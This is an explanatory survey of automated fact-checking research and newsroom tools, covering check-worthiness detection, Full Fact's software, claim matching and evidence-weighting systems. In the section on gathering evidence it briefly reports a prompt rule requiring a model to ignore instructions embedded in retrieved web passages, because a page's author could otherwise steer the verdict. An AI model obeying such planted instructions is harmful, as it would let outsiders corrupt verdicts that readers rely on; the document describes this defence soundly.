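Other researchers improved the labels instead of the training method. The dataset in *A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates* (2019) combines the choices of nine news and fact-checking organisations, so a claim that PolitiFact skipped may still have a label from another outlet. The number of outlets that chose a sentence indicates its priority, which suits ranking better than a yes-or-no label. Majer and Šnajder write that they know of no other dataset with graded labels. Fact-checkers comment on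 a repeated claim only once, so Atanasova and colleagues, who organised the 2018 competition, searched the transcripts and labelled the repetitions too.

### Labels that people dispute

ClaimBuster avoids missing labels because coders judged every sentence, but of the 101 coders whose labels counted, 86 were students and four were journalists. A high ClaimBuster score means that a sentence resembles those that American students, after some training, thought the public would care about. About a fifth of the sentences were skipped by at least one coder as too hard to judge, and 220 never got a clear majority for any label. The researchers gave those 220 sentences their most frequent label, and a program trained on the data treats those labels as certain.

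Some of a program's apparent mistakes are therefore cases where the label is doubtful. Majer and Šnajder collected the sentences that all three of their LLMs got wrong under every wording of the prompt. In one, a presidential candidate calls American policy in Central America a failure that "has actually increased Cuban and Soviet influence". Its official label is "not check-worthy", though a journalist could reasonably have checked it. In the governors' speeches, the models rejected "Too many people are struggling to make ends meet", which the annotators had accepted as a factual claim. The models were arguably right if "Birmingham is small" counts as too vague.

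Low agreement among annotators does not always lead to low scores. The annotators of the environmental claims agreed only moderately, with an alpha of 0.47, but BERT still reached an F1 of 0.82. Annotators agreed better on the Covid tweets, with a kappa of about 0.7, but none of the programs that Majer and Šnajder ran exceeded an F1 of 0.58 on check-worthiness, and the best earlier result they cite is 0.70. The tweets contain sarcasm, and the researchers had reduced a graded scale to two classes, which grouped jokes, trivia and dull facts together under "no". A program can also learn the annotators' regular habits, even those unrelated to importance.

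### Numbers, speakers and unfamiliar material

Number words are the clearest example of such a habit. Going by the ClaimBuster shares, a rule that flagged every sentence with a number would find nearly half of the check-worthy ones. But it would also flag "Two days ago we ate lunch at a restaurant", one of the researchers' examples of an unimportant sentence, which has both a number and a past-tense verb. Newer models can distinguish trivial claims with numbers from important ones, but some preference for numbers remains. In their prompt, Amatya and colleagues told the LLMs to score quantitative claims highest, which puts non-quantitative claims such as the one about Russian loans at a disadvantage.

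The preference for figures can affect which subjects get attention. In the 2016 primary debates, social issues made up about 9% of the claims that CNN and PolitiFact checked but only about 2% of the sentences ClaimBuster scored highly. The program's choices matched the journalists' much better on the economy, where politicians often use figures. Among the four leading candidates, Donald Trump had the fewest sentences with high scores and the most with low ones. He may have made fewer factual claims in those debates, or the scorer may have undervalued a speaker who asserts things without figures. In the second case, a newsroom that relied on the scores would have checked him less than his rivals because of his speaking style. Hassan and colleagues did not test which explanation was right.

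Programs usually perform worse on material unlike their training data. The ClaimBuster team applied its debate-trained model to 1,000 political tweets, 39 of which were check-worthy. Five of the ten tweets it ranked highest were check-worthy, as were 19 of the top 100, compared with 94 of the top 100 for debates. Much of that drop came from the rarity of check-worthy tweets, since even a perfect ranking could have put only 39 in the top 100, and a random one would have put about four there. The model's top 100 still contained about half of the check-worthy tweets, which would save a reader a good deal of time, but she would have to read about five tweets for each one worth checking.

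Hyben and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on four languages absent from the training data: Italian, Macedonian, Burmese and Dutch. The better model, mDeBERTa, fell from 92% to 87%, and XLM-R, a smaller version of the model that Factiverse uses, fell from 92% to 81%. On informal posts, XLM-R fell from 87% to 73%, in a test where guessing would score nearly 50%. Health and politics dominated both sets, and the mix of topics stayed roughly constant, so the figures reflect the effect of a new language more than a new subject. A newsroom covering a new subject in a new language, as happens in the first days of a war or an epidemic, should expect a larger drop.

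## How fact-checkers use ranked claims

A detector that does well on a test can still overwhelm a newsroom with false alarms, because very little of what people say and write is worth checking. Suppose a system takes in 300,000 sentences a day and 1% of them, or 3,000, deserve a fact-checker's attention. Its detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. About 94% of its flags would be right on a test with equal numbers of worthy and unworthy sentences, but only about 14% would be right on the day's material. These rates are invented, and the table repeats the calculation for a detector that wrongly flags only 1%.

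| | 5% wrongly flagged | 1% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Worthy sentences flagged | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Other sentences flagged | 14,850 | 2,970 |
| All flags | 17,250 | 5,370 |
| Share of flags that are right | 14% | 45% |
| Worthy sentences missed | 600 | 600 |
| Reading time at ten seconds a flag | 48 hours | 15 hours |

The better detector triples the share of correct flags, but reading them would still take someone fifteen hours a day, and more than half would be useless. If a second filter keeps 80% of the sentences worth checking in the first column and 10% of the others, 1,920 and 1,485 remain, so 56% of the flags are correct. This assumes the two filters make unrelated mistakes, but models trained on the same labels will often make the same ones. The second filter also loses another 480 sentences worth checking.

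Even a perfect detector would send 3,000 sentences worth checking each day to a charity like Full Fact, which publishes fewer than two checks a day. Fact-checkers therefore need a short list from the top of a ranking. A list of fifty leaves out at least 2,950 of those sentences, so the software's ranking matters a great deal.

### A morning's list at Full Fact

Full Fact AI, the charity's own software, follows newspapers, television, radio, podcasts, online video, social media and Hansard. Each organisation that uses it chooses which sources to monitor. The software transcribes speech and splits all the text into sentences, which then pass through several models. Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025) describes most of these models.

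One model assigns each article to one or more of 17 topics, such as health or education, which it learned from 10,000 labelled articles. Another, a version of BERT that Full Fact fine-tuned on its own annotations, labels the type of each claim. Predictions are removed at this point because fact-checkers usually cannot verify them. According to the charity, labelling cuts the volume from hundreds of thousands of items to tens of thousands. Other models identify who is making each claim. This can be difficult because a newspaper may report one politician's account of what another said, as Full Fact's head of AI, Andy Dudfield, explains in Computing's *Scaling up fact checking*. A further model scores the claims for check-worthiness, and each morning fact-checkers see the highest-scoring ones under each topic heading.

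Nearly all the claims the software finds never get their own fact-check. If it found 20,000 claims on a weekday and each of the forty or so organisations that use it published two checks, together they would cover 80 claims, or 0.4%. Earlier checks may already answer some of the rest.

More recently, Full Fact has added generative models that estimate how much harm a claim could do. *The UK's fact-checkers are sending their AI to help Americans cover elections* (Nyariki, 2025) reports that these models follow the harm model Cunliffe-Jones developed. Users can choose to see the claims likely to do the most harm first.

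When Full Fact's researchers applied the same harm model by hand to 112 published checks, they had already established the facts and could look for signs that people believed the claim. A program that scores a new sentence has much less information. The first step in the harm model, judging how wrong the claim is, is a particular problem because Full Fact wrote in February 2025 that it never asks an AI model whether a claim is true, which it thought no model could reliably answer. The program could assume that the claim is false, as fact-checkers do on the short form they fill in before a check, or it could guess. Nyariki does not explain which the program does, or give a figure for how often its scores match a fact-checker's judgement.

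The software also alerts staff when somebody repeats a claim that the charity has recently checked, as it did with the growth claim. During live events such as Prime Minister's Questions, the weekly session in the House of Commons, it transcribes people as they speak, so fact-checkers can learn of a repeated claim while the politician is still on air. Between events, they can search the whole collection by keyword, speaker, party or type of source to help them find out how widely a claim has spread.

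Long videos need a different approach because watching hours of conversation to find one false claim is impractical. For these, Full Fact has built a prototype called Raphael, which uses Google's Gemini model, according to News Machines' *How Full Fact scales human fact checking with AI*. The model looks for passages that make a specific health claim, give specific advice or use emotive language, and ranks them. Fact-checkers then watch the top passages. In one popular podcast, the tool led them to the section containing serious vaccine misinformation.

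Once the software has ranked the claims, staff do the rest of the work. When newspapers misreported a study of prostate cancer screening, the check-worthiness ranking brought the claim to a fact-checker's attention. The fact-checker emailed the study's author, who corrected the report and wrote to a newspaper, which then corrected its coverage.

Full Fact still runs a morning rota alongside the ranking. Staff search X and Meta's library of public posts by hand for misleading claims that are going viral, as one of the charity's journalists describes in *From deepfakes to conspiracy theories*. An editor commissions the new checks at a 9.45 meeting. Readers add claims that the staff would otherwise have missed.

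Organisations in 30 countries use the tools, in three languages, and in 2024 they monitored twelve national elections with them. After adopting the tools, 25 Arabic-speaking organisations published over 200 checks of claims they had found with them, and many began monitoring live events for the first time. Ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, Full Fact offered American newsrooms subsidised licences. These figures show that fact-checkers find the software useful enough to keep using, but estimating how many of the 200 claims they would have found without it would require a comparison with similar newsrooms that lacked the tools.

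### Letting fact-checkers set the weights

Ranking tools use different criteria. Logically Facts, a fact-checking organisation, describes a topic-specific "urgency score" that takes account of how new a claim is and whether somebody has already dealt with it. Meta's tool for its partner organisations combined users' reports with measures of popularity, but fact-checkers could not see how, and complained that they did not know whether the ranking matched their aims.

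Liu, Gwizdka and Lease (2025), in *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness*, built a prototype that handed this decision to the user. They trained four simple classifiers on tweets about Covid to estimate whether a claim was verifiable, likely to be false, likely to be harmful and of interest to the public. Each classifier was right about 70 to 75% of the time. A fact-checker moved a slider between 0 and 1 to set the weight of each quality, and the list reordered itself at once. For every claim, the program multiplied each classifier's probability P by the slider's weight W, squared the result and added up the squares:

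score = (W₁P₁)² + (W₂P₂)² + …

Suppose the classifiers rate "The hospital has lost 300 nurses since March" 0.9 for verifiability and 0.4 for harm, and "They have stopped testing the drinking water" 0.5 for verifiability and 0.9 for harm. If a fact-checker sets the weight for verifiability to 1 and the weight for harm to 0.3, the nurse claim scores 0.82 and the water claim 0.32. If she swaps the weights, the nurse claim scores 0.23 and the water claim 0.83, so the order reverses. Squaring the weighted ratings makes the list respond more strongly when she moves a weight's slider, though mainly for claims that the classifier already rates highly.

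Sixteen people from five continents tried the tool: fourteen working fact-checkers and two researchers who had done the job before. Each used the four-slider version and a simpler one with a single "checkworthy" slider on different sets of tweets. They first collected every interesting claim they could find, then chose the three most worth checking.

The fact-checkers' slider settings did not quite match their stated views. They rated all four qualities as important on a five-point scale, from 4.44 for verifiability to 4.81 for harm. But during the task they gave verifiability an average weight of 0.77 and public interest only 0.39, although they had rated public interest slightly higher. They also found it hardest to tell in advance which claims were likely to be false.

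Liu and colleagues found, from interviews and records of slider movements, that most participants considered the qualities in order instead of weighing them all together. They began with a condition that a claim had to meet, then considered qualities that depended on the situation, and looked at the rest only if they had time. Eight participants showed this pattern clearly and six showed part of it. Fact-checkers interviewed by Sehat and colleagues had described their choices as unsystematic, so people may be more methodical at this task than they realise. The prototype may also have encouraged the habit, since its four labelled sliders are easy to adjust one at a time.

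Most participants who named a first condition said that evidence must be able to settle the claim. Three Indian fact-checkers put harm first. One said that when an opinion is dangerous enough, his organisation publishes other relevant opinions in response, even if there is nothing to check. This is sensible where a rumour can start a riot, but it goes beyond fact-checking as most of the profession defines it. A claim detector that discards opinions would hide such posts from him. A British participant said that his priorities changed with the news. Harm came first at the height of the pandemic, but topic and public interest mattered more while his team was checking claims about Israel and Gaza.

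Participants could also describe a new criterion in words, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored the tweets on it. Some wrote precise requests, such as claims that cite an American database of reported vaccine reactions. Others, who did not know what they were looking for, asked for content "aimed to cause chaos". Together with the four sliders, these filters cut the average number of searches from 2.6 to 0.5, but they did not clearly help people find better claims. Several participants struggled to put their criteria into words, and GPT-3.5 was already an old model when the study came out.

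Participants preferred the four sliders to one, and two said that the tools they used every day were like black boxes by comparison. It is much less certain that they chose better claims. Liu and colleagues report that participants with four sliders found an average of 2.06 of their final claims in the first phase, before anyone wrote a filter, compared with 1.44 for one slider. But everybody had to finish with three claims in either version, so the difference mostly reflects when people found their claims. Nobody judged whether the claims were good choices. The participants were also searching about 500 old tweets on a subject whose outcome they knew, which is far easier than judging new rumours.

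### When the ranking follows the majority

Fact-checkers who adjust a ranking still look mostly at the top of it, and many rankings favour claims that spread widely. Large groups can spread a claim more easily than small ones. Neumann and Wolczynski (2023), in *Does AI-Assisted Fact-Checking Disproportionately Benefit Majority Groups Online?*, used a simulation to test whether fact-checking based on such rankings benefits large groups more.

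Neumann and Wolczynski took the links between real Twitter users and simulated what those users would post, read and pass on. The network had a majority community with about 75% of the users, a minority community and a very small group of experts. There were two topics, one that mattered more to the majority and one that mattered more to the minority. They give the example of labour law for citizens and labour law for immigrant workers. Each user had a level of false belief about each topic, which rose with every piece of misinformation they read and fell with every piece of accurate information. The researchers tuned the model until false claims spread further than true ones in roughly the way an earlier study of real Twitter data had found.

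Halfway through the simulation, a program began scoring claims by multiplying how check-worthy users would find them by how widely they would probably spread. Fact-checkers reviewed the highest-scoring claims, and any they found to be false disappeared from the network. The researchers then compared each community's beliefs with what they would have been without fact-checking, giving more weight to the topics that mattered to each user. In the table, a larger number means a larger reduction in false belief, and only rows within the same group are comparable.

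| Choice | Option | Majority's gain | Minority's gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which claims fact-checkers take | Highest scores overall | 0.035 | 0.018 | 1.94 |
| | Highest scores in each topic | 0.029 | 0.022 | 1.32 |
| Which claims the program learns from | Most viral overall | 0.024 | 0.018 | 1.33 |
| | Most viral in each community | 0.041 | 0.022 | 1.86 |
| Who labels those claims | Random users | 0.017 | 0.010 | 1.70 |
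| | Equal numbers from each community | 0.031 | 0.017 | 1.82 |
| | The community that knows the topic best | 0.048 | 0.032 | 1.50 |

When fact-checkers checked the claims at the top of the list, the majority gained almost twice as much as the minority. Dividing their time equally between the two topics reduced the ratio between the two groups' gains to 1.32, but the average gain across the network fell from 0.030 to 0.025. An editor who does this accepts somewhat more misinformation overall in return for a fairer distribution of the benefit.

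Giving each community an equal share of the training examples had the opposite effect on the ratio. The minority gained slightly more than before, but the majority's gain rose by about four times as much. Multiplying by predicted spread probably explains part of this, because the final score favours claims popular in the largest community, whichever examples the program used to learn check-worthiness. The ratio alone can mislead here, because the minority was better off in absolute terms even though it fell further behind.

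In the simulation, the largest gains came from having people who knew the subject label the claims. This is plausible, but the formula printed in the paper makes knowledgeable users unlikely to mark misinformation as worth checking and likely to mark accurate claims. Labels produced that way should have helped little, so the formula or the program probably contains an error. The result about expert labellers is therefore less certain than the comparison of how fact-checkers use the list.

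Neumann and Wolczynski offer their figures to rank the options, not to predict results on a real platform. In their simulation, a fact-check removes every copy of a claim, which no real fact-check does, and the topic of each claim is known exactly. They also built the two communities' unequal interests into the model, so the simulation cannot show that any particular minority is losing out, but it does show how a ranking can serve a group badly without ever mentioning it.

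Full Fact lists claims under topic headings, which resembles the fairer option, but its 17 topics are broad. A rumour about seasonal work permits would still compete with every other political story under the same heading.

### Claims that never reach the list

Fact-checkers who work from a ranked list may stop noticing its mistakes. The closest evidence comes from an experiment on readers, reported in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), in which people saw headlines together with an LLM's judgement of them. The model identified 90% of the false headlines, but on average its help did not make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. When it wrongly labelled a true headline false, people believed that headline less. The result probably applies only in part to fact-checkers, who are trained to look for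 evidence and would catch many such errors.

Fact-checkers are much less likely to notice a claim that the software ranks too low than one it ranks too high. A trivial remark near the top of the list wastes a few seconds, but if a dangerous claim is at number 9,000, the newsroom may never learn that it exists. All sixteen participants in the slider study said that a substantial part of what they checked came from monitoring tools. Six put the share at 40 to 60%, eight at 60 to 90%, and two at almost everything. Liu and colleagues had sought people who had used such tools, so other fact-checkers may depend on them less.

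A shared ranking can also lead different people to the same claims. With the single slider, the sixteen participants made about 84 selections in the first phase, spread over 63 different tweets. With four sliders, they made about 87 selections but chose only 43 different tweets. The two versions used different tweets, which may account for some of the gap. Some duplication is useful, since a second opinion can expose a mistake, but if the effect is real, forty organisations using the same software could check fewer different claims between them.

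Some claims never enter the software. One of the Indian fact-checkers learned about rumours from people who wrote to his organisation's WhatsApp helpline. When a claim arrived that way, he assumed it was circulating widely in private messages, even if a search of Facebook and Twitter found only a few posts. A system that uses only public posts would have scored such a claim as obscure.

Fact-checkers can review what the software leaves out, but the work is tedious. In the example with 300,000 sentences, the first detector leaves 282,750 unflagged, and 600 of those are worth checking. A fact-checker who read unflagged sentences at random would find one claim worth checking in about every 470. She could save time by sampling only subjects or languages where she suspects the program does badly, but she would then learn little about the others. Without any sampling, retraining can reinforce the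 program's errors. If fact-checkers choose claims from the ranked list and developers retrain the program on those choices, the new examples will also lack the claims it used to rank low.

Fact-checkers would still miss claims if they abandoned the ranked list. Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, point out that even diligent fact-checkers who choose without a system fail to catch potentially harmful claims before they spread. People who scroll through X also miss claims, partly because X ranks what it shows them too. Full Fact's mix of software, a monitoring rota and readers' tips is a reasonable precaution, since one method may find a claim that another misses.

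### Why newsroom tools last or stop

Other organisations gave journalists ranked claims before Full Fact did. The Duke Reporters' Lab's Tech & Check Alerts service used ClaimBuster to pick promising statements from television transcripts and emailed them to fact-checkers. Chequeado, an Argentine fact-checking organisation, built Chequeabot, which searches the country's media for checkable claims and sends them to Chequeado's newsroom. In both cases, journalists still chose which claims to check and did the research, so a bad suggestion did little harm.

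Duke's other system, Squash, listened to a debate or speech and tried to put relevant earlier fact checks on the viewer's screen within seconds. It could do this only if somebody had already checked the claim, and viewers would see a wrong match before an editor could stop it. Full Fact's live tool is also limited by the shortage of earlier checks, but it sends its alerts to fact-checkers, who can ignore the bad ones.

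Many fact-checkers relied on tools that belonged to the platforms. Meta has closed CrowdTangle, which showed journalists which posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. It has also ended its American fact-checking programme, which gave partners lists of suspect posts. Both were useful to fact-checkers, but Meta decided whether to keep them. An organisation that builds its own software avoids this risk, but has to find the money to maintain it.

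Much of Full Fact's money for this came from Google, which gave the charity, Africa Check, Chequeado and the Open Data Institute a shared three-year grant of $2 million, according to Research Live's *Full Fact wins Google AI grant*. Google's support lasted from 2019 to 2025, according to Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust*, and Full Fact (2025) announced in October 2025 that it had ended. The charity had received over £1 million the year before, either directly from Google or from funds it supports, and all of this funding had been cut or not renewed. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, thought that Google and other large American technology companies were influenced by a perceived need to please the US administration, as Nyariki reports.

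The loss greatly reduced funding for the software. Tobitt reports in *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m* that £443,482 of the 2024 money was for the AI tools. That was about 15% of the charity's total income of £2.9 million. Full Fact lists £205,978 from the same source for the same purpose in 2025, less than half as much. Its total income was still slightly higher that year, at just over £3 million, so most of the effect would come later. The charity cut 11 posts, about a quarter of its staff, at the end of 2025, according to Press Gazette. Donations from individuals have risen since, and a foundation has made a significant grant, but together they have not filled the gap.

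The International Fact-Checking Network reported that Dudfield has urged funders to support long-term teams, because non-profit organisations too often focus on a flashy launch and then neglect maintenance. Ranking software needs more maintenance than most software, because new subjects and new forms of speech make old training examples less useful, and somebody has to keep the connections to hundreds of sources working.

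Selling licences to other fact-checkers brings in some money, but few of them have much to spend. In IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026), 76% of organisations described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis. Of the 141 that gave a budget for 2025, 37% had $100,000 or less.

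## From a selected claim to a verdict

Once a fact-checker has picked a claim, the next step is claim matching, which means finding out whether somebody has already checked it. If so, the earlier research may settle the matter within minutes. Otherwise, the fact-checker or a program has to verify the claim from scratch.

### Searching earlier checks

A matching program first searches an archive of published checks for claims that resemble the new one. Then the program or a person decides whether any of them is the same claim. In 2025, SemEval, a yearly set of competitions in language processing, tested the search step. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) explains that entrants received social media posts and had to return ten claims for each post from an archive of up to 272,447 fact-checked claims. The score, success@10, is the share of posts for which at least one of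 the ten was a correct match. The organisers identified correct matches using links that fact-checkers had left, either in the ClaimReview tags of their articles or in the warnings that Facebook and Instagram attach to posts.

The writer of one German post mocks anyone who believes in elections and asserts that an occupation statute would lapse if turnout fell below 50%. The matching claim in the archive is "Germany is an occupied country". The two texts share almost no words, and the writer assumes the claim without stating it.

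BM25, the simplest method in the competition, compares the words in two texts and gives more weight to rare ones, so it works poorly on such pairs. Embedding models turn each text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning, and pick the archived claims whose lists are closest to the post's. Several of the best teams trained these models further on the organisers' pairs, which moves each post closer to its correct claim and away from wrong ones, especially those that look right. TIFIN India, which placed third on posts and claims in the same language, translated everything into English, retrieved fifty claims with an embedding model and had an LLM reorder them.

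| Success@10 | Post and claim in the same language | Mostly in different languages |
|---|---|---|
| Best entry | 0.960 | 0.859 |
| Best of the organisers' four baselines | 0.859 | 0.705 |
| BM25 | 0.812 | 0.603 |

The ten-point drop between languages is clear. The scores only weakly support the organisers' further conclusion that programs do worse in languages absent from the training data, here Polish and Turkish. The best entry scored 0.926 on Polish and 0.948 on Turkish, no worse than its 0.926 on Portuguese and 0.916 on English, which were both in the training data. BM25, which learns nothing from the training pairs, also did worst on Polish, so the Polish posts may have been harder to match.

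*UWBa at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025), by one of the teams, criticizes success@10 for giving a correct claim in tenth place as much credit as one in first. This matters little to a fact-checker who reads all ten, but a program that automatically attaches an earlier fact-check to a post needs the right one at the top.

The scores may also be too low, because fact-checkers had not recorded every valid link between a post and a claim. Three of the researchers inspected the claims retrieved for 87 posts and found many good matches missing from the data. A program that returns one of these matches gets no credit for it. In about 15% of the recorded pairs, only a picture or video connects the post with the claim. The best entry still scored 96%, so it probably found some of those claims from the topic alone.

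### Similar claims with different answers

SemEval did not test whether programs can tell a true match from a claim that is only similar. In each invented pair below, the two claims look alike, but the verdict on the earlier claim does not apply to the new one.

| Earlier claim | New claim | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Unemployment is at a ten-year low", in 2019 | The same sentence in 2026 | The ten years in question |
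| "One child in five in Wales is obese" | "One child in five in Portugal is obese" | The country, and so the statistics to look up |
| "Seven million cases are on the waiting list" | "Seven million patients are on the waiting list" | The unit, since one patient can have several cases |
| "The tap water contains lead" | "The mayor said that the tap water contains lead" | The mayor's words now need checking, and perhaps the water as well |
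| "The vaccine causes strokes" | "The vaccine does not cause strokes" | The verdict reverses, though the old evidence still applies |

An embedding model is likely to place each pair close together because the words are nearly the same. So the model is useful for searching but unreliable for the verdict, which depends on comparing details one by one.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) includes a prompt that shows what such a comparison can look like. The prompt is for judging evidence, but most of its rules suit matching equally well. Under its rules, a passage about a planet is irrelevant to a claim about a chemical element of the same name. For a claim that somebody said something, the model has to check the speaker, the exact statement and the time separately.

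A false match usually does more damage than a missed one. A fact-checker repeats some work if a program overlooks an earlier check, but if the program matches a claim to the wrong check, an accurate speaker's claim may be labeled "false" because of a check of somebody else's claim.

### Gathering evidence and weighing it

If no earlier check fits, the program has to look for evidence. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes a typical sequence, built around Qwen3-4B, a small LLM. The model plans web searches, summarises what they return, combines the summaries, searches again where something is missing and chooses a verdict. For the minister's claim about British growth, it would need to search for the latest IMF and OECD forecasts for every large European economy, because a search for her own words would mostly return reports of what she said.

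The program must then determine each source's stance on the claim. The prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* has four labels for a passage: supports the whole claim, supports part of it, refutes at least one of its assertions, or is irrelevant. The model must not fill gaps from memory. It must ignore any instructions inside the passages, since the writer of a web page could otherwise control the verdict.

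Search tools differ in the quality of the sources they find. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat on 100 claims across five misinformation-prone topics. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited more non-credible sources on sensitive topics.

Finally, the program combines the stances into a verdict. A simple vote works badly when many pages repeat a falsehood and one contradicts it. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoVer*, therefore have an LLM score every source from 0 to 1 on four qualities: how directly it addresses the claim, whether it concerns the same people, time, place and numbers, how reliable it is, and how much factual information it adds. The average of the four is the source's weight. Here is how that might work for the growth claim, with invented scores:

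| Source | Stance | Directness | Same details | Reliability | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News report 1, quoting the minister | Supports | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| News report 2, quoting the minister | Supports | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| News report 3, quoting the minister | Supports | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| The IMF's projections | Refutes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

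A vote would find the claim supported by three to one. The weights give 0.90 for and 0.95 against, so the claim fails. A fourth news report would reverse the result, with 1.20 for and 0.95 against, so weighting alone does not solve the problem. Before it accepts a "supported" verdict, CoVer also drops the weakest sources and asks the LLM whether those that remain confirm the claim independently or merely quote it.

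Zhang and colleagues tested CoVer on posts from X, using Community Notes, which are corrections written by volunteers, as evidence. On posts with conflicting notes it was right 86% of the time, but about 81% of the posts in the collection are labelled "refuted", so a program that always gave that answer would do almost as well. CoVer's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on refuted and supported posts, was 64.5%. These figures imply that it recognised nearly all the refuted posts but only about three in ten of the supported ones. Its safeguards against accepting falsehoods evidently lead it to reject many accurate posts.

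### From Wikipedia sentences to real claims

Much of the early research on verdicts used FEVER, a collection of over 185,000 claims that James Thorne and colleagues published in 2018. People wrote the claims from Wikipedia sentences, and programs had to find the relevant passages and answer "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". One false claim, that Telemundo is an English-language television network, can be refuted with a single Wikipedia page. Programs could also learn shortcuts. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) note in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* that the wording of a claim often influenced models trained on such data.

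MultiFC, from 2019, replaced invented claims with real ones from 26 fact-checking organisations and used Google to collect evidence for each. AVeriTeC, from 2023, also takes its claims from fact-checkers but allows only evidence that was available before the claim was made. A program has to present its evidence as questions and answers. One possible verdict covers conflicting evidence and "cherry-picking", where a claim is true but misleading because the speaker left out important context. The remark that an opponent voted against tax cuts 127 times could fall into this class, which FEVER has no label for.

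Putta and colleagues report that ClaimCheck reached an accuracy of 76.4% on AVeriTeC, higher than earlier systems that used much larger models. ClaimCheck searched the live web, whereas the benchmark supplies a fixed set of pages. A live search years after a claim appeared can return the fact-checker's article that settled it, so the score depends partly on how well developers filter such articles out.

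### Falsehoods that nobody has refuted yet

Fact-checkers often have to check a false claim before anyone has published evidence against it. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, give the example of the claim that half a million sharks could die for the Covid-19 vaccine. If this were true, newspapers would report it, but because it is false, nobody had any reason to publish a statement that vaccine makers were not killing sharks.

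The fact-checkers refuted the claim about sharks by tracing its source. The people who made it had wrongly assumed that the vaccines contained squalene, an oil from shark livers. A document about the ingredients refutes the claim only if one knows that it rests on this assumption. Glockner and colleagues call this knowledge a source guarantee, an assurance that the evidence concerns the claimant's actual reason for the claim. A fact-checker cannot get it from the text of the claim alone.

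To see how common the problem is, they read PolitiFact and Snopes checks of 100 false or mostly false claims. They set aside 25 claims that depended on images, scam pages or similar material, and sorted the other 75 by the main way the fact-checkers had refuted them.

| Main way of refuting the claim | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that the reasoning behind it fails | 35 | The shark claim |
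| Tracing it to a source that nobody should trust | 14 | A terrorist in Barcelona is Barack Obama's cousin, from a satirical article |
| Finding evidence that contradicts the claim itself | 20 | Obama's policies caused rolling blackouts, which had natural causes |
| Establishing that no trusted evidence supports it | 5 | |
| Relying entirely on experts' statements | 1 | |

Only the 20 claims in the third row (about 27%) suit a program that searches for contradicting evidence. In a pilot, two of the researchers chose the same strategy for nine claims out of ten, so the proportions are probably about right for these two American outlets, but may differ for others.

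Programs had nevertheless scored well on real claims, and Glockner and colleagues traced this to leaked evidence, meaning text that existed only because a fact-checker had already reached a verdict. Among 16,244 false claims in MultiFC, at least 69.7% came with such evidence. The researchers also trained a BERT model on the evidence snippets without the claims. On PolitiFact's claims, it reached a macro F1 of 0.60 where the evidence contained a leak and 0.22 where they detected none. The model had largely learned to recognise phrases such as "the story is a hoax".

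They also read the evidence for 100 claims in which their automatic search had found no leak. Only 15 had any original evidence against them. Forty had evidence in their favour, and in 35 of those cases it was itself misinformation. A program that counts sources would therefore often confirm a new falsehood.

This is a strong objection to testing programs on a bare sentence and a set of trusted documents. It applies less to a program that can open the original post, follow its links and look for earlier versions, as a journalist would. Glockner and colleagues recommend building such systems.

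### Claims less than a day old

Arya and colleagues designed RealTiCheck for news that is still developing. The system uses LLMs and web search to find news about the claim, judge each document and decide whether the evidence as a whole supports the claim. On existing benchmarks it reached a macro F1 of 0.81, higher than comparable earlier systems.

Keeping only evidence documents relevant to the claim improved macro F1 by 14.7%, compared with 5.9% for keeping only mainstream news. Applying both filters improved it by 19.1%.

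Arya and colleagues also varied the evidence threshold, the share of documents that must support a claim before the system accepts it. If three of the eight articles returned by a search support a claim (37.5%), the system accepts it at a threshold of 25% but not at 75% or by majority vote. To their surprise, majority voting often did worse than a specially chosen threshold.

They then hired seven professional fact-checkers, who judged 174 claims over six days. Every claim was under 24 hours old, so neither the professionals nor the program could rely on a finished investigation. The table compares the program's "supported" verdicts with the fact-checkers' judgments.

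| Condition | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 25% | F1 | 0.83 |
| Threshold of 75% | Precision | 0.88 |
| Only claims on which the fact-checkers were unanimous | F1 | 0.87 |

At the higher threshold, precision was 0.88, so the professionals had not accepted about 12% of the claims that the system called supported. This threshold would usually miss more of the claims they had accepted, so its precision does not make it better overall. An organisation worried about endorsing false claims would choose it for routine work. The low threshold gives a better balance of precision and recall, as measured by F1, perhaps because only a few outlets have written about a true claim within its first day. The system's higher score on claims on which the professionals were unanimous suggests that some of its errors are on claims that professionals also disagree about.

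These results are good for such recent material, but they measure performance on supported claims, and fact-checkers care mostly about the others. F1 on supported claims also depends on how common those claims are. If about 71% of the claims were supported, a program that accepted every claim would reach 0.83. The test covers only one week of news.

Missing counter-evidence isn't a problem for RealTiCheck because it doesn't have to refute claims. It labels a new rumour that no outlet has confirmed "not supported", which is the right warning for the shark claim. But a true report that only one witness has posted gets the same label, so the system wouldn't be able to tell the two apart during the first hours of an emergency.

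### Political claims and supplied evidence

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 LLMs from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. The models had to assign each claim one of PolitiFact's six labels, from "true" to "pants on fire". Without outside evidence, their macro F1 scores ranged from roughly 0.1 to 0.3, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. Random guessing would score about 0.17 if the six labels were equally common.

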